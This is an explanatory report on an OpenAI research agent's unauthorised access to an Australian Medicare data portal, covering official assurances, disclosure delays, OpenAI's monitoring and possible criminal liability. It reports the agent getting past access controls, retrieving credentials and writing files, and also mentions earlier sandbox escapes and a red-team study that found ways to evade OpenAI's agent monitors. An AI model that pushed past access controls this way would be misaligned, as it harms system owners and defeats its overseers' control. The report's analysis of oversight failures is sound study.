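OpenAI has confirmed part of the researchers' account. In its Australian apology, five days after Transluce's first report, it acknowledged the failed attempts on AIHW. According to Bot Mutiny, by late September the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had targeted them, and it expected to find more cases as it searched its records. It is less clear whether OpenAI accepts that its agents were behind the attempts on the University of New Mexico and Data USA.

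## What officials said about personal information

On 24 September, journalists' first question to Albanese was how many of Australia's 27 million people the incident had affected. He replied that "at this point in time" there was "no evidence that any individuals have been impacted". OpenAI and other ministers have given much the same answer, but with different degrees of certainty, and they have not all ruled out the same things.

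The table lists the main statements in order. Information Age quotes OpenAI's email, the Prime Minister of Australia transcript contains Albanese's September remarks, and Xinhua quotes Marles. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) paraphrases OpenAI's later position. Albanese's November remark comes from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

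| Date | Speaker | Wording | Degree of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | OpenAI, email | "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials" | Result of the company's own review |
| 24 September | Albanese, opening statement | No personal information "believed to have been accessed at this stage" | A belief, with investigations "ongoing" |
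| 24 September | Albanese, answering a question | "no evidence that any individuals have been impacted" | Provisional |
| 24 September | Marles | "No individual's medical data was accessed here" | Unqualified |
| Reported 20 October | OpenAI | No evidence of access to records about individual patients or clients (paraphrase) | Result of the company's own review |
| 10 November | Albanese | "minor in terms of direct implications" | Unqualified, but about consequences rather than files |

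Marles spoke within hours of Albanese, and nothing made public in between explains why he was so much firmer. He may have had newer advice, or he may have dropped the qualifications to reassure people. Some press reports also stated OpenAI's position more firmly than the company had. In *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*, Kanchwala (2026) reported that OpenAI said the agent had accessed no patient records, but the company had told Services Australia only that it had found no evidence of such access.

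ASD, Services Australia and the privacy regulator do not appear to have published their own findings. The public has heard from ASD and Services Australia only through Albanese, who praised ASD for establishing the facts quickly and passed on some of Services Australia's advice. The regulator's silence does not show whether the assurance is correct. Australian agencies must notify the regulator of a breach of personal information that is likely to cause serious harm, so if the assurance is correct, Services Australia had nothing it was required to report. But the regulator might also stay silent because an investigation was unfinished.

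### Records, information and data

OpenAI referred to both "patient-level records" and "personal information" in its email. Albanese referred to personal information and "anyone's Medicare details", and Marles referred to medical data. Which term is used matters most for records that have a code in place of a name.

After the 2016 release of coded Medicare histories, the privacy regulator took the view that the patients were not reasonably identifiable. On that view, such a file contains no personal information in the legal sense, so a minister could truthfully say that an agent had accessed no personal information even if it had copied thousands of patients' histories. There is no sign that Albanese was relying on this legal distinction. OpenAI's email covers coded histories because they are still patient-level records, and Marles's statement also covers them on an ordinary reading.

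OpenAI's later position, as EconoTimes paraphrases it, adds "clients", who are presumably people using Services Australia's other programmes, such as welfare payments, but no longer mentions personal information in general. EconoTimes may simply have shortened the statement, or OpenAI may have become more careful after finding that the model had retrieved credentials, since a login can include an employee's name. Retrieving an employee's name would matter little to patients, but it would make a blanket denial about personal information slightly wrong.

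### No evidence of access and evidence of no access

Investigators who have read a complete record of everything the agent received, and found no patient records in it, have evidence that the agent did not access any. If they have only searched a partial record, they can say only that they found no evidence of access. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the search was to detect access if it had happened.

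Some invented figures show how much the quality of the search matters. Suppose that someone begins by thinking there is a 10% chance that the agent read patient records. If OpenAI's search would catch such access nine times out of ten, finding nothing should reduce the 10% to about 1%:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

The numerator is the chance that the agent read the records and the search missed it, and the denominator is the total chance of finding nothing. If the search would catch the agent reading records only half the time, finding nothing lowers the 10% to just over 5%.

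Nobody outside the investigation can say how good OpenAI's search was, but the company has reversed what it said about credentials. The email mentioned credentials and patient records in the same sentence, so if the first review missed the credentials, it could have missed patient records too.

That weakens the email as evidence about patients. But whatever further checking turned up the credentials apparently turned up no patient records, and OpenAI repeated its assurance about patient records while withdrawing the one about credentials. The later statement is therefore better evidence than the email, although both report finding "no evidence".

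### What the portal holds

The conclusion that the agent read no patient records could be based on what the portal's server held, OpenAI's records of the run, or a forensic examination of the server. The server's contents would be the strongest evidence, because if it held no patient-level records, the agent could not have read any there, however many files it opened.

According to EconoTimes, the government said the portal is separate from the systems that handle Medicare claims, payments and personal information. Anyone can confirm part of this by using the portal, which produces only totals. But the files in question are those behind the reports, and only Services Australia and anyone it gives access can list them.

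The portal's totals come from counting patients' claims. If that counting happens on another system and Services Australia copies only the finished totals to the portal, the portal's server does not need patient-level records. If the portal counts claims each time a visitor requests a report, it needs access to data much closer to the claims themselves. The government's reference to separate systems suggests the first arrangement, which is safer and the obvious way to build a public statistics site, but officials have not described the arrangement in any detail.

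Even a well-designed server can accumulate files that nobody meant to leave there, such as an old backup or a test spreadsheet. Officials could rule these out with a full inventory of the portal's files, but not from a description of its purpose. Services Australia was able to make such an inventory in September and may have done so, but it has not published the result.

### OpenAI's records of the run

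An agent learns what a file contains only when the software around it passes the contents to the model. OpenAI ran that software, so a complete log would contain everything the model read, and someone who reviewed it could produce positive evidence that the agent had not accessed personal information. No other party could observe the run as directly.

The log could establish what the model saw, but not necessarily everything it changed on the server. OpenAI says the model ran commands and saved files there, and a command can have effects that don't appear in its output.

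Once the reviewers had singled out this run from billions of others, they could have read it from beginning to end. The company has not said whether they did.

OpenAI offered Services Australia "supporting evidence" in its email, and the company's staff briefed officials on 22 September. If the evidence included the full log, the government could have checked OpenAI's conclusion itself. Neither side has said what OpenAI provided. Either could easily disclose this without helping an attacker, and doing so would make the assurance considerably more convincing.

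### The examination of the server

Services Australia's cybersecurity staff began their own work on 14 September, 87 days after the access. Information Age describes the first step as "initial validation to confirm that the vulnerability is valid". The staff confirmed the vulnerability the next day with the help of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. This showed that an outsider could get in, which is easier to establish than what a particular outsider had read three months earlier.

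That job fell to the forensic investigation, which ASD assisted. A server's records are valuable here because OpenAI did not produce them. They can show when requests arrived and whether files changed. They are often less complete about which files a program only read, and many organisations delete detailed logs after a few weeks or months to save space. If Services Australia's logs did not go back to June, its investigators would have had to rely on OpenAI's account for much of what happened.

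By 14 September, Services Australia was carrying out "remediation and security hardening activities". It was right to fix a known weakness, but changes to a server can overwrite traces of earlier activity unless someone has made a copy first. Nothing published shows whether staff made one.

Marles said without qualification that the agent had accessed no individual's medical data. He may well have been right, but he could not have been reporting the investigation's final result, because the investigation was still under way nearly four weeks later, on 20 October, according to EconoTimes.

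Albanese set up the government's rapid review to judge whether existing processes were suitable for responding to AI-related cyber incidents, not to check the agent's actions. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reported on 10 November that he had "unveiled findings" of the review, but the government released only the recommendations. Albanese suggested that the government was withholding the full report for national security reasons, according to Information Age.

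Marles said that, according to the report, Australia's existing cybersecurity protections were "really good". He was speaking about the government's defences in general, so the remark is not a finding about the files on one server. It is also in tension with his description in September of the portal's fence as not particularly high.

### Doubts about the investigation

Experts' public criticism has mostly not been about personal information. Several Australian AI researchers and specialists called for OpenAI to be prosecuted for its conduct, an argument that does not depend on whether the agent saw patients' data.

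In November, the Australian Computer Society, a professional body for technology workers that also publishes Information Age, asked the government to set "clear capability requirements" for the people who investigate serious AI incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "How will we know they have the capability to do the job?"

Ralson was discussing the government's plans for future incidents and did not dispute what ministers had said about patients. But the point also applies to OpenAI's assurance, because checking it would take someone who can interpret an AI agent's log as well as a server's. Marles's comments on the rapid review that week are a partial answer. He said that the agencies overseeing Australia's cybersecurity were "among the best in the world at what they do". That is a reason to trust their work, but the public would have a better one if it could see some of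 that work.

### Totals and patient histories

If the agent retrieved only aggregate statistics, the risk to patients is low because a total does not link one event in a person's life to another. Someone who knows that a neighbour saw a doctor in March can find the March total for the neighbour's state and age group, but will learn nothing more about the neighbour from it. In coded patient-level records, the same knowledge could help to identify the neighbour's whole history, even without names.

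The Medicare data that the government published in 2016 carried this risk. In August that year, iTnews reported the release of a billion-line "de-identified" dataset. In late September, it reported that the health department had withdrawn the dataset after a breach of doctors' details, which researchers blamed on poor encryption. By December 2017, iTnews was reporting that patients could have been identifiable too and that the privacy commissioner was investigating.

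The 2016 release was far more serious than anything OpenAI or the government has described at the portal. It let anyone download linked histories covering three decades, and withdrawing the dataset could not recover the copies people had already made. At the portal, one company's agent obtained some totals, which Marles says have since become public.

Totals can sometimes reveal information about individuals. For example, if one table shows five claims by women in a territory and another shows four by women under 85 there, subtraction reveals a single claim by a woman aged 85 or over. In a small community, people may know who she is. Statistical agencies hide small numbers partly to prevent this, and the portal does so by printing an asterisk in place of the figure.

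The asterisks also raise a minor doubt about the non-public files. If the server stores the hidden figures, an agent that got behind the public pages could in principle have read them. Neither OpenAI nor the government has suggested that this happened. The figures would still count as aggregate statistics, and each could reveal at most one fact about a very small group, much less than a linked history would.

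### The wider network

Albanese also said of Services Australia's other systems, "Evidence currently available is there is no broader compromise to the Services Australia network." Like his assurance about personal information, this statement describes the evidence on 24 September and leaves open what investigators might find later.

The word "broader" also implies that some compromise occurred, which is more accurate than Marles's claim that the system "has not been in any way compromised". The agent opened non-public files and wrote files to the server, which is a compromise in the usual sense, although none of the accounts mentions any interruption to the service.

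Marles was wrong by any ordinary definition if he meant the portal, but he may have meant Medicare as a whole. Xinhua described the incident as a breach of the country's "universal healthcare system", and the "system" in Marles's remark could be the one that processes claims and pays benefits. If so, he agreed with Albanese but spoke with much more confidence.

The credentials make concerns about the wider network harder to dismiss than concerns about patient records. On 28 September, four days after Albanese spoke, OpenAI first publicly acknowledged that the model had retrieved the credentials. A password or key can matter far more than the file that contains it, because it may give access to another system.

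*OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*, in the trade publication iTnews, suggested that the news "may explain government's alarm". This is plausible, because officials could have learned of the credentials at the briefing on 22 September, but the public has no way of telling whether they did. If they did, Albanese's statement about the network already took the credentials into account, but if they learned of them only later, the statement needed checking again.

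To check, Services Australia would need to find out what each credential opened, look for any use of it on other systems since June, and replace it. The agency can do all of this without OpenAI's help, and could get quite a definite answer if its login records go back far enough. OpenAI's log would help confirm that the agent had not tried the credentials anywhere else.

The government also began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported on 29 September. The article presents the move as part of the response to the breach but does not explain it. If the portal was already separate from the systems holding that data, the breach was not an obvious reason to move it. The government may have been guarding against future attacks or bringing forward work it had already planned. The move suggests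 that the government was less comfortable with its existing arrangements than Marles implied, but it is not evidence that the agent reached the data.

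## How the incident was found and reported

Services Australia learned of the agent's access to the portal's server from OpenAI, which took almost eight weeks to find it and then waited another four to report it. No published account suggests that anyone at the agency noticed the agent in June. Albanese told the public 97 days after the access.

The table gives the sequence in eastern Australian time. Most of the dates come from Information Age's timeline of the papers Gallagher tabled on 23 November. The approximate date she heard of the incident comes from Albanese's press conference, and the date of the first contact with OpenAI comes from the Guardian, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) summarises.

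| Date and time | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| Wednesday 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| Thursday 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| Friday 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia finds the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| Monday 14 September | Services Australia begins its first checks | 87 |
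| Tuesday 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and reports to ASD | 88 |
| About Friday 18 September | Services Australia tells Gallagher | 91 |
| Saturday 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears | 92 |
| Tuesday 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| Thursday 24 September | Albanese announces the incident | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident internally and at least 29 more to email Australia, and the government took a further 14 to tell the public. The papers show only that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August (11 August in the United States), so it may have known for longer than 29 days before it sent the email.

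The agent got in at 4am or later and the email arrived at 2.42am, so the delay before the email was an hour or two short of 83 full days. Reports that put it at 84 days, as Novaknown does in its headline, mix American and Australian dates. Coincidentally, 84 days is the time from the access to the afternoon when someone at Services Australia first saw the email.

### The search through past runs

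OpenAI found the Medicare run because of a different incident. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents reached working systems at Hugging Face and executed commands there, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI then began reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity to see whether its models had affected any other organisations, and found the Australian cases. Without the July incident, OpenAI might not have found the Medicare run, because nothing published suggests that any other check was about to catch it.

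*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), published in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the BBC the company learned of the breach while reviewing "misaligned model activity". So the reviewers were searching for a type of behaviour, without a complaint or tip from Australia.

OpenAI had billions of runs to search, so it must have left most of the sorting to software. By early October, it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026).

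OpenAI says it identified the activity at Services Australia and the three other bodies in mid-August. It did not find the case involving New South Wales bushfire data until 29 September, although that access also occurred in June. Either the first pass of the search missed it, since a search on this scale finds only activity that matches its filters, or the reviewers had not yet reached it. The number of known incidents therefore partly depends on how far the review has progressed.

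OpenAI had also seen warning signs before June. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's technical report on the July incident. In late May, about three weeks before the Medicare run, OpenAI had seen models escape their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them during a test, and had let the evaluation continue. The May evaluation was a different exercise, and stopping it would not necessarily have led anyone to check on an agent that was looking up spending on skin medicines. But the escapes gave OpenAI a reason to look harder at what its other experimental agents were doing online.

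Constantin's article appeared on 26 August. OpenAI had known about the Medicare run for at least two weeks by then, but did not tell Services Australia for another two weeks.

### Monitoring in June

OpenAI had a system for catching misbehaving agents before the Medicare run. In March 2026, it described how it monitored the agents it used internally to write code, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. After each session, an AI model examined the agent's actions and written reasoning for behaviour inconsistent with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sent suspicious cases to people for review.

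The system probably did not cover the agent at the portal, because OpenAI applied it to coding agents in "standard internal deployments" and this agent was doing web research in a training or evaluation run. Even if the system had covered it, it could not have stopped the agent, because it reviewed sessions only after they ended. But it might have brought the incident to OpenAI's attention within days, since such a system ought to flag an agent that works around blocks and opens non-public files.

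Firmer evidence comes from about a month later. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* in October 2026, after two researchers spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring as it stood in July. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model trains on scored attempts.

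OpenAI has said only that the Medicare run took place during "internal training and evaluation", without saying which. If the run was part of reinforcement learning, most likely no automated monitor was checking it. Nobody found the run for eight weeks, which suggests that any monitoring in place did not work in this case.

Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Coker that the biggest lesson was how long both OpenAI and the Australian government took to detect the incident. He warned other organisations to assume that they could not see what their agents were doing either, unless they monitored them as they ran. His criticism of the government is partly fair, since the portal belonged to Services Australia, whose logs may have recorded the visit. But one visitor's unusual requests are easy to miss on a busy public website, and OpenAI could have detected the incident more easily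 because it ran the agent.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in its apology it had strengthened its research safeguards with more network restrictions and wider monitoring. EconoTimes reported on 20 October that the company had blocked live internet access in the affected research environments.

Of these measures, the block protects outsiders most directly, because an agent that cannot reach the live internet cannot get into a government website, whatever it has learned to do when it meets an obstacle. Such barriers can fail, though, as they did when models escaped their sandbox in May. The block also limits training, because a model that is learning to research online needs something to search, although stored copies of web pages can meet some of that need. The word "affected" suggests that other research environments may still have live access.

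OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, gives a fuller account of the company's monitoring, which has four automated layers. The lowest is a set of activation probes, small detectors that look for signs of trouble in the numbers a model computes internally. Above them are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond, aiming to step in before an incident escalates, which is a clear advance on the after-the-fact reviews that OpenAI described in March.

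The company also says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This closes the gap METR found, at least for the most capable models, but a weaker model with internet access can still do damage. OpenAI has not named the model in the Medicare run, so it is unclear whether that model was capable enough to be covered.

OpenAI says it tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The Medicare run would be an obvious test case, and if OpenAI published how quickly the new monitors flag it, outsiders could measure the improvement.

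### The email of 10 September

OpenAI's security team emailed its notice to Services Australia at 2.42am on a Thursday in Canberra (9.42am on Wednesday in San Francisco). In five paragraphs, OpenAI described what its model had done on the server, gave its assurance about patient records and offered to brief the agency's security staff. The company told Victoria's health department the same day.

The address was an inbox that Services Australia keeps for members of the public to report cybersecurity problems. There is a case for using it, because organisations publish such addresses so that outsiders who find a weakness can reach the technical staff, and a security team that often reports weaknesses would use one routinely.

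But besides the weakness, OpenAI had to report that its own model had entered the system, read internal files and written to the server. Such a report needs to reach someone who can decide within hours whether to take a website offline or call in ASD. OpenAI could have telephoned the agency or written to a senior official as well as using the inbox, but none of the accounts mentions it doing so.

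OpenAI's wording probably slowed things down too. According to Information Age, the email was about a "security vulnerability", which usually means a flaw that someone might exploit, but an OpenAI model had already exploited this one. Services Australia's staff used the same language four days later to describe their first checks. The label does not fully excuse the agency, because anyone who read the whole email would have seen that the model had been inside the server. Still, a subject line about a breach by an AI agent would have been harder to treat as routine.

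The email's tone was also criticised. *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization* (Landymore, 2026) mocked its casual sign-off, "Best". On 8 October, the Guardian reported that AI had helped to write the email. The Romanian news site HotNews covered the story the same day in *Ironia OpenAI* (Stoian, 2026), which presented it as ironic that one robot had broken into government servers and another had written the apology.

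The headline exaggerates a little, because the email was a notification and OpenAI's public apology came 19 days later. Using AI to draft a letter is also fairly ordinary, particularly at a company that sells the software. The important question is whether someone who knew the facts checked the draft. The email contained an assurance about credentials that OpenAI later had to reverse. There is no evidence that the AI drafting caused this, and an incomplete investigation is the more likely explanation.

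### From the inbox to the Prime Minister

Services Australia found the email at 2.12pm on Friday 11 September, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. The team responsible for the inbox checked it in a "daily sweep", according to the papers.

A once-a-day check explains only part of this wait. If staff had checked the inbox at about the same time every day, they would have found the email on Thursday afternoon, less than 12 hours after it arrived. Instead, it went unnoticed all Thursday. Perhaps nobody checked the inbox that day, or someone did and missed the email. If the checks had no fixed time, Thursday's could also have taken place before 2.42am, though that seems unlikely.

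The team began "triaging" the email, or working out how urgent it was, on Friday afternoon. Information Age's timeline has no entry for the weekend. On Monday, the cybersecurity staff began their first checks. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, also gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability" that day. Analysts in the agency's Cyber Security Operation Centre continued the work overnight.

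That centre operates around the clock, so the agency had people on duty on Friday night and throughout the weekend. The delay seems to have come more from a decision about urgency, or the lack of one, than from a staff shortage.

Services Australia reported the matter to ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre on Tuesday, after confirming the vulnerability. This was five days after the email arrived and four days after the agency found the email. According to Bot Mutiny, the news site TechCrunch said in September that the reason for the delay was unclear. The tabled papers explain at least part of the delay, as staff were confirming the flaw before passing the report on.

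It is sensible to check most reports sent to a public inbox before acting on them, because many are mistaken, and an email from someone claiming to be OpenAI and confessing to a break-in could easily have been a hoax. The agency could have told ASD on Friday that it had an unconfirmed report and kept checking, and ASD would have lost little if the report had proved false.

The news took nine days from the email to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. ASD had known for four days by then.

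Albanese said on 24 September that when ASD received the report, "it wasn't clear what the details were". That is believable, but OpenAI had offered in its email to explain them. Services Australia did not contact the company until 22 September, 12 days after the offer and a week after confirming the vulnerability. This is the weakest part of the government's handling, because staff spent days trying to establish facts they could have asked OpenAI for while doing their own checks.

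According to Information Age, the emails and text messages also show that staffers worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. They had good reason to think it might. On 16 September, OpenAI had published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a policy for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, along with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. That period includes June, but none of the six reports can have openly identified the Medicare run, because the Australian public did not hear about it until 24 September.

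Albanese announced the incident from New York, where he was attending the United Nations. He had spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, earlier that day. Coker writes that the announcement came a day after Altman called for strong global standards on AI safeguards in a speech to the UN Security Council, though the speech and the announcement both took place on 23 September in New York.

A journalist asked Albanese whether he had held the news back until he could talk to Altman. "This was about ascertaining the facts," he replied. The dates largely support his account of the final stage. His office had known for five days, and officials had held their technical briefing with OpenAI only two days earlier. Most of the government's avoidable delay had come before the news reached him.

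### Albanese's complaint and OpenAI's apology

Albanese complained on 24 September that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had then sent the news to "just the public mailbox". Asked whether he objected to the delay or to how OpenAI had told the government, he said "it was both", according to the Prime Minister of Australia transcript.

Another journalist asked how long the government had taken to get the email out of that mailbox. Albanese resumed his account at 15 September, when Services Australia reported to ASD, and did not mention the day and a half the email had sat unread or the weekend that followed. The journalist may simply have interrupted him mid-sentence. The Guardian soon reported that the agency had read the email on 11 September, but the times and what staff did next became public only when the papers were tabled.

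OpenAI's first response did not deal with either complaint. A spokesperson said, "We notified the organizations and are providing technical information to support their investigations" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The statement was accurate, but by OpenAI's own account, it had told AIHW only that day, 24 September, six days after it told the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

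OpenAI said the activity at AIHW had not met its thresholds for disclosure because the access seemed consistent with what the public could do. It did not specify those thresholds in its apology. Its explanation covers the statistics the agents downloaded, but not their failed attempts to get past AIHW's access controls. Most organisations would want to know about such attempts, if only to check that they had failed.

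OpenAI was more candid in its apology, which Australians read on 29 September: "We also should have handled our response better." It said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The original plan made some sense, since a vague or mistaken warning can waste an agency's time. But if OpenAI was waiting until it could be thorough and accurate, it did not achieve that. After at least 29 days, it sent a five-paragraph email, and one of the main assurances in it did not last. A short warning in mid-August would have told Services Australia most of what it needed to start looking.

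The delay also gave other people time to find and use the same weakness. OpenAI knew of this way into a government server by 12 August at the latest, but the government did not, and Services Australia began repairs 33 days later, on 14 September. The credentials that the agent had retrieved may have stayed in use throughout that time. No evidence has emerged that anyone else exploited the weakness, but OpenAI could not have ruled that out at the time.

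Marles met Altman earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the incident, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny. Altman may not have known about it. If so, the news was also slow to spread within OpenAI, whose security team had recorded the incident by 12 August.

Kwon repeated the apology at the parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He acknowledged that the hacks should not have happened and that the company's response was not "good enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that its initial responses "fell short".

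Along with the apology, OpenAI offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from a US$1 billion fund that helps organisations find and fix security weaknesses. It also promised an Australian taskforce, which it expected to finish its work by the end of the year. The Queenslander reported that Albanese called the company "constructive and open" on 29 September, five days after he had called its conduct unacceptable.

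The later evidence supports his complaint about the delay. OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days, and it knew about the incident for at least 29 of those 83. The government's 14 days look slow for an agency with a round-the-clock security centre, but that does not excuse OpenAI, which had known for twice as long and said nothing.

The complaint about the inbox is weaker. A direct call to a senior official would have avoided the 35 and a half hours that the email sat unread, and probably the weekend's delay as well. It is not clear that a call would have sped up the following week, when Services Australia had confirmed the vulnerability but had not yet taken up OpenAI's offer to explain it.

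Since then, the government has proposed making it compulsory to report such incidents, and OpenAI has reported the bushfire case more quickly, in about two days.

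## How the conduct was judged

Ministers and OpenAI described the run in ways that imply different things about what anyone intended and how much harm followed. The difference matters legally as well as politically because the most relevant Australian offence depends on what a person intended and knew.

### Words for the same acts

On 24 September, Albanese said that the agent had "infiltrated" a government website and gained "unauthorised access", according to the Prime Minister of Australia transcript. Novaknown reported that he also called the incident a "hack", a word that he did not use in his opening statement but that headline writers used much more freely. Marles adopted OpenAI's term "misaligned", and PM&C, the prime minister's department, wrote of "mis-aligned activity" in the review's terms of reference that day.

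Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its models had taken "actions we did not intend" and Marles as calling the incident "relatively minor".

| Wording | Who used it | What it implies about intent | What it implies about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Infiltrated" | Albanese; government media release of 10 November | Deliberate, stealthy entry | Serious, though unspecified |
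| "Hack" | Albanese, according to Novaknown | Deliberate entry past a barrier | Nothing in particular |
| "Rogue AI agent" | Government media release of 10 November | The agent defied its makers | A continuing danger |
| "Misaligned" | OpenAI, Marles, PM&C | The developers wanted something else | Nothing in particular |
| "Actions we did not intend" | OpenAI | No human purpose behind the acts | Nothing in particular |
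| "Relatively minor" | Marles | Nothing | Small |

The day after the announcement, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported researchers' doubts that the agent had needed to hack anything. It also quoted Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who was unsure that this was "a hack in the normal sense of the term". These doubts were reasonable while so little was public, but they became harder to sustain once OpenAI acknowledged that its model had gained non-public access, run commands and written files, which can fairly be called a hack in everyday language.

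"Infiltrated" is less fair because it suggests stealth, and nobody has published evidence that the agent hid its activity on the portal. "Rogue" implies that the agent broke its instructions, which the public has not seen. It also puts the blame on the software, which is an odd choice for a government that wants to hold developers responsible.

Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT's School of Computing Technologies, objected to OpenAI's word "misaligned", telling Information Age it was "a bit disingenuous, because the models are programmed to overcome obstacles". She has a point, although the word can still be accurate. Developers may reward a model for persistence without wanting it to persist past an access control. In that case, "misaligned" correctly describes the difference between what they wanted and what the model did, but it omits their part in causing that difference.

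OpenAI's claim that it did not intend the acts is credible, and no evidence contradicts it. But the acts were not accidental, because the agent kept looking for a way in after it was blocked, to find the figure a person had asked for. As far as anyone knows, no person chose the methods it used.

Marles called the incident both "unacceptable" and "relatively minor". These judgements are compatible because the first is about the conduct and the second is about its effects. The evidence so far supports both, but the second would need revising if the credentials the agent retrieved gave access to anything important.

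### Whether a state was behind it

On 24 September, a journalist asked Albanese about the timing of the announcement and whether the AI had started this itself or there was "a state actor behind this". Albanese addressed the timing first, saying, "This was about ascertaining the facts." He had already attributed the run to OpenAI's own research team.

No evidence made public since then suggests that a government was responsible. Cory Alpert, a University of Melbourne researcher who served in the Biden White House, wrote in *Hostile acts without intent*, published by the Lowy Institute, that there was no suggestion Washington had ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI did not appear to have ordered it either.

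Alpert was more worried about how governments will interpret such events. If a Russian or Chinese company's agent had done the same thing, he argued, Australia would have assumed that somebody had made a political choice. With agents, that assumption can be wrong. Australia had weeks to investigate the Medicare incident, but in a military crisis, leaders might have only minutes to tell an accident from an attack. The word "hostile" in his title is slightly inaccurate, because it describes an attitude and he argues that nobody had one. "Unauthorised", the word used in Australian criminal law, would avoid the problem.

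### The offence of unauthorised access

Blaine Hattie, principal at Sutton Laurence King Lawyers, told Information Age that he could not ascertain whether anyone had committed an offence. He gave "unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data" as a relevant example. This is section 478.1 of the Commonwealth Criminal Code, which Parliament added in 2001 and widened in 2012. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. A prosecutor must prove that:

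- a person caused unauthorised access to restricted data, or unauthorised modification of it
- the person intended to cause that access or modification
- the person knew that it was unauthorised.

The prosecutor does not have to prove any damage or show that the data was sensitive. "Relatively minor" is therefore no defence, although it could affect the sentence or the decision to prosecute. The offence also covers conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, so it matters little that OpenAI is based in the United States.

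"Restricted data" means data held in a computer behind an access control system. The term is narrower than "non-public files", because a file that a website merely fails to advertise is non-public but may not be legally restricted. A prosecutor would have to show which controls protected which files, and Albanese's general reference to "blocks" would not be enough. The low fence that Marles described would not weaken the prosecution's case, because the definition sets no minimum standard for the control.

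Access is unauthorised if the person who causes it is not entitled to cause it, and OpenAI accepted in its apology that its models had lacked authorisation. It is harder to identify a person who had the necessary intention and knowledge.

The offence applies to "a person", and an AI agent is not one. Hattie explained that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge, which makes agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". Even a written chain of reasoning in which the model recognised a refusal and decided to get around it would not make the model guilty, though it could be useful evidence about what its developers had trained it to do.

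The researchers who set the task could satisfy the first element. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and starting an agent with a live internet connection arguably does.

Intention is much harder to establish. The Code treats people as intending a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The researchers meant the agent to obtain data about medicines, but OpenAI says they expected it to use published statistics. The company draws such questions from a large collection, so possibly nobody had this question in mind when the run began, let alone this website.

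They would also have had to know at the time that the access was unauthorised, so what OpenAI's reviewers learned in August does not count as knowledge in June. The company's experience in May, when models escaped a closed test environment, might show that some staff knew agents could misbehave. But awareness of a risk is closer to recklessness, which is enough for some offences but not for this one. The conclusion would be different if someone had seen the agent meet refusals during the run and let it continue, or had told it to get past them. No published account suggests that either happened.

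A company can commit the offence, and the Code treats what employees do within the scope of their jobs as the company's own acts. It does the same for the acts of a company's "agents", but the word has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, so it is unlikely to cover the company's software.

To attribute intention or knowledge to a company, a prosecutor must show that it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. The prosecutor can prove this through what directors or senior managers did, a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or a failure to maintain a culture that required people to obey it.

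Corporate culture looks like the most promising route in a case like this. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI rewarded models for persistence, gave them access to the live internet and did not watch them closely enough. The company could answer that it wanted its models to use public sources, searched billions of its own runs for misbehaviour and reported what it found, though late. Its failings also look more like negligence than permission, and negligence is not enough for this offence.

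Hattie concluded that proving fault would be "very difficult" where an agent acts in ways its operator did not direct or foresee. That seems right on the public evidence, but a prosecutor with access to the prompt, the training rewards and the staff's messages might reach a different conclusion.

### Kwon's evidence to parliament

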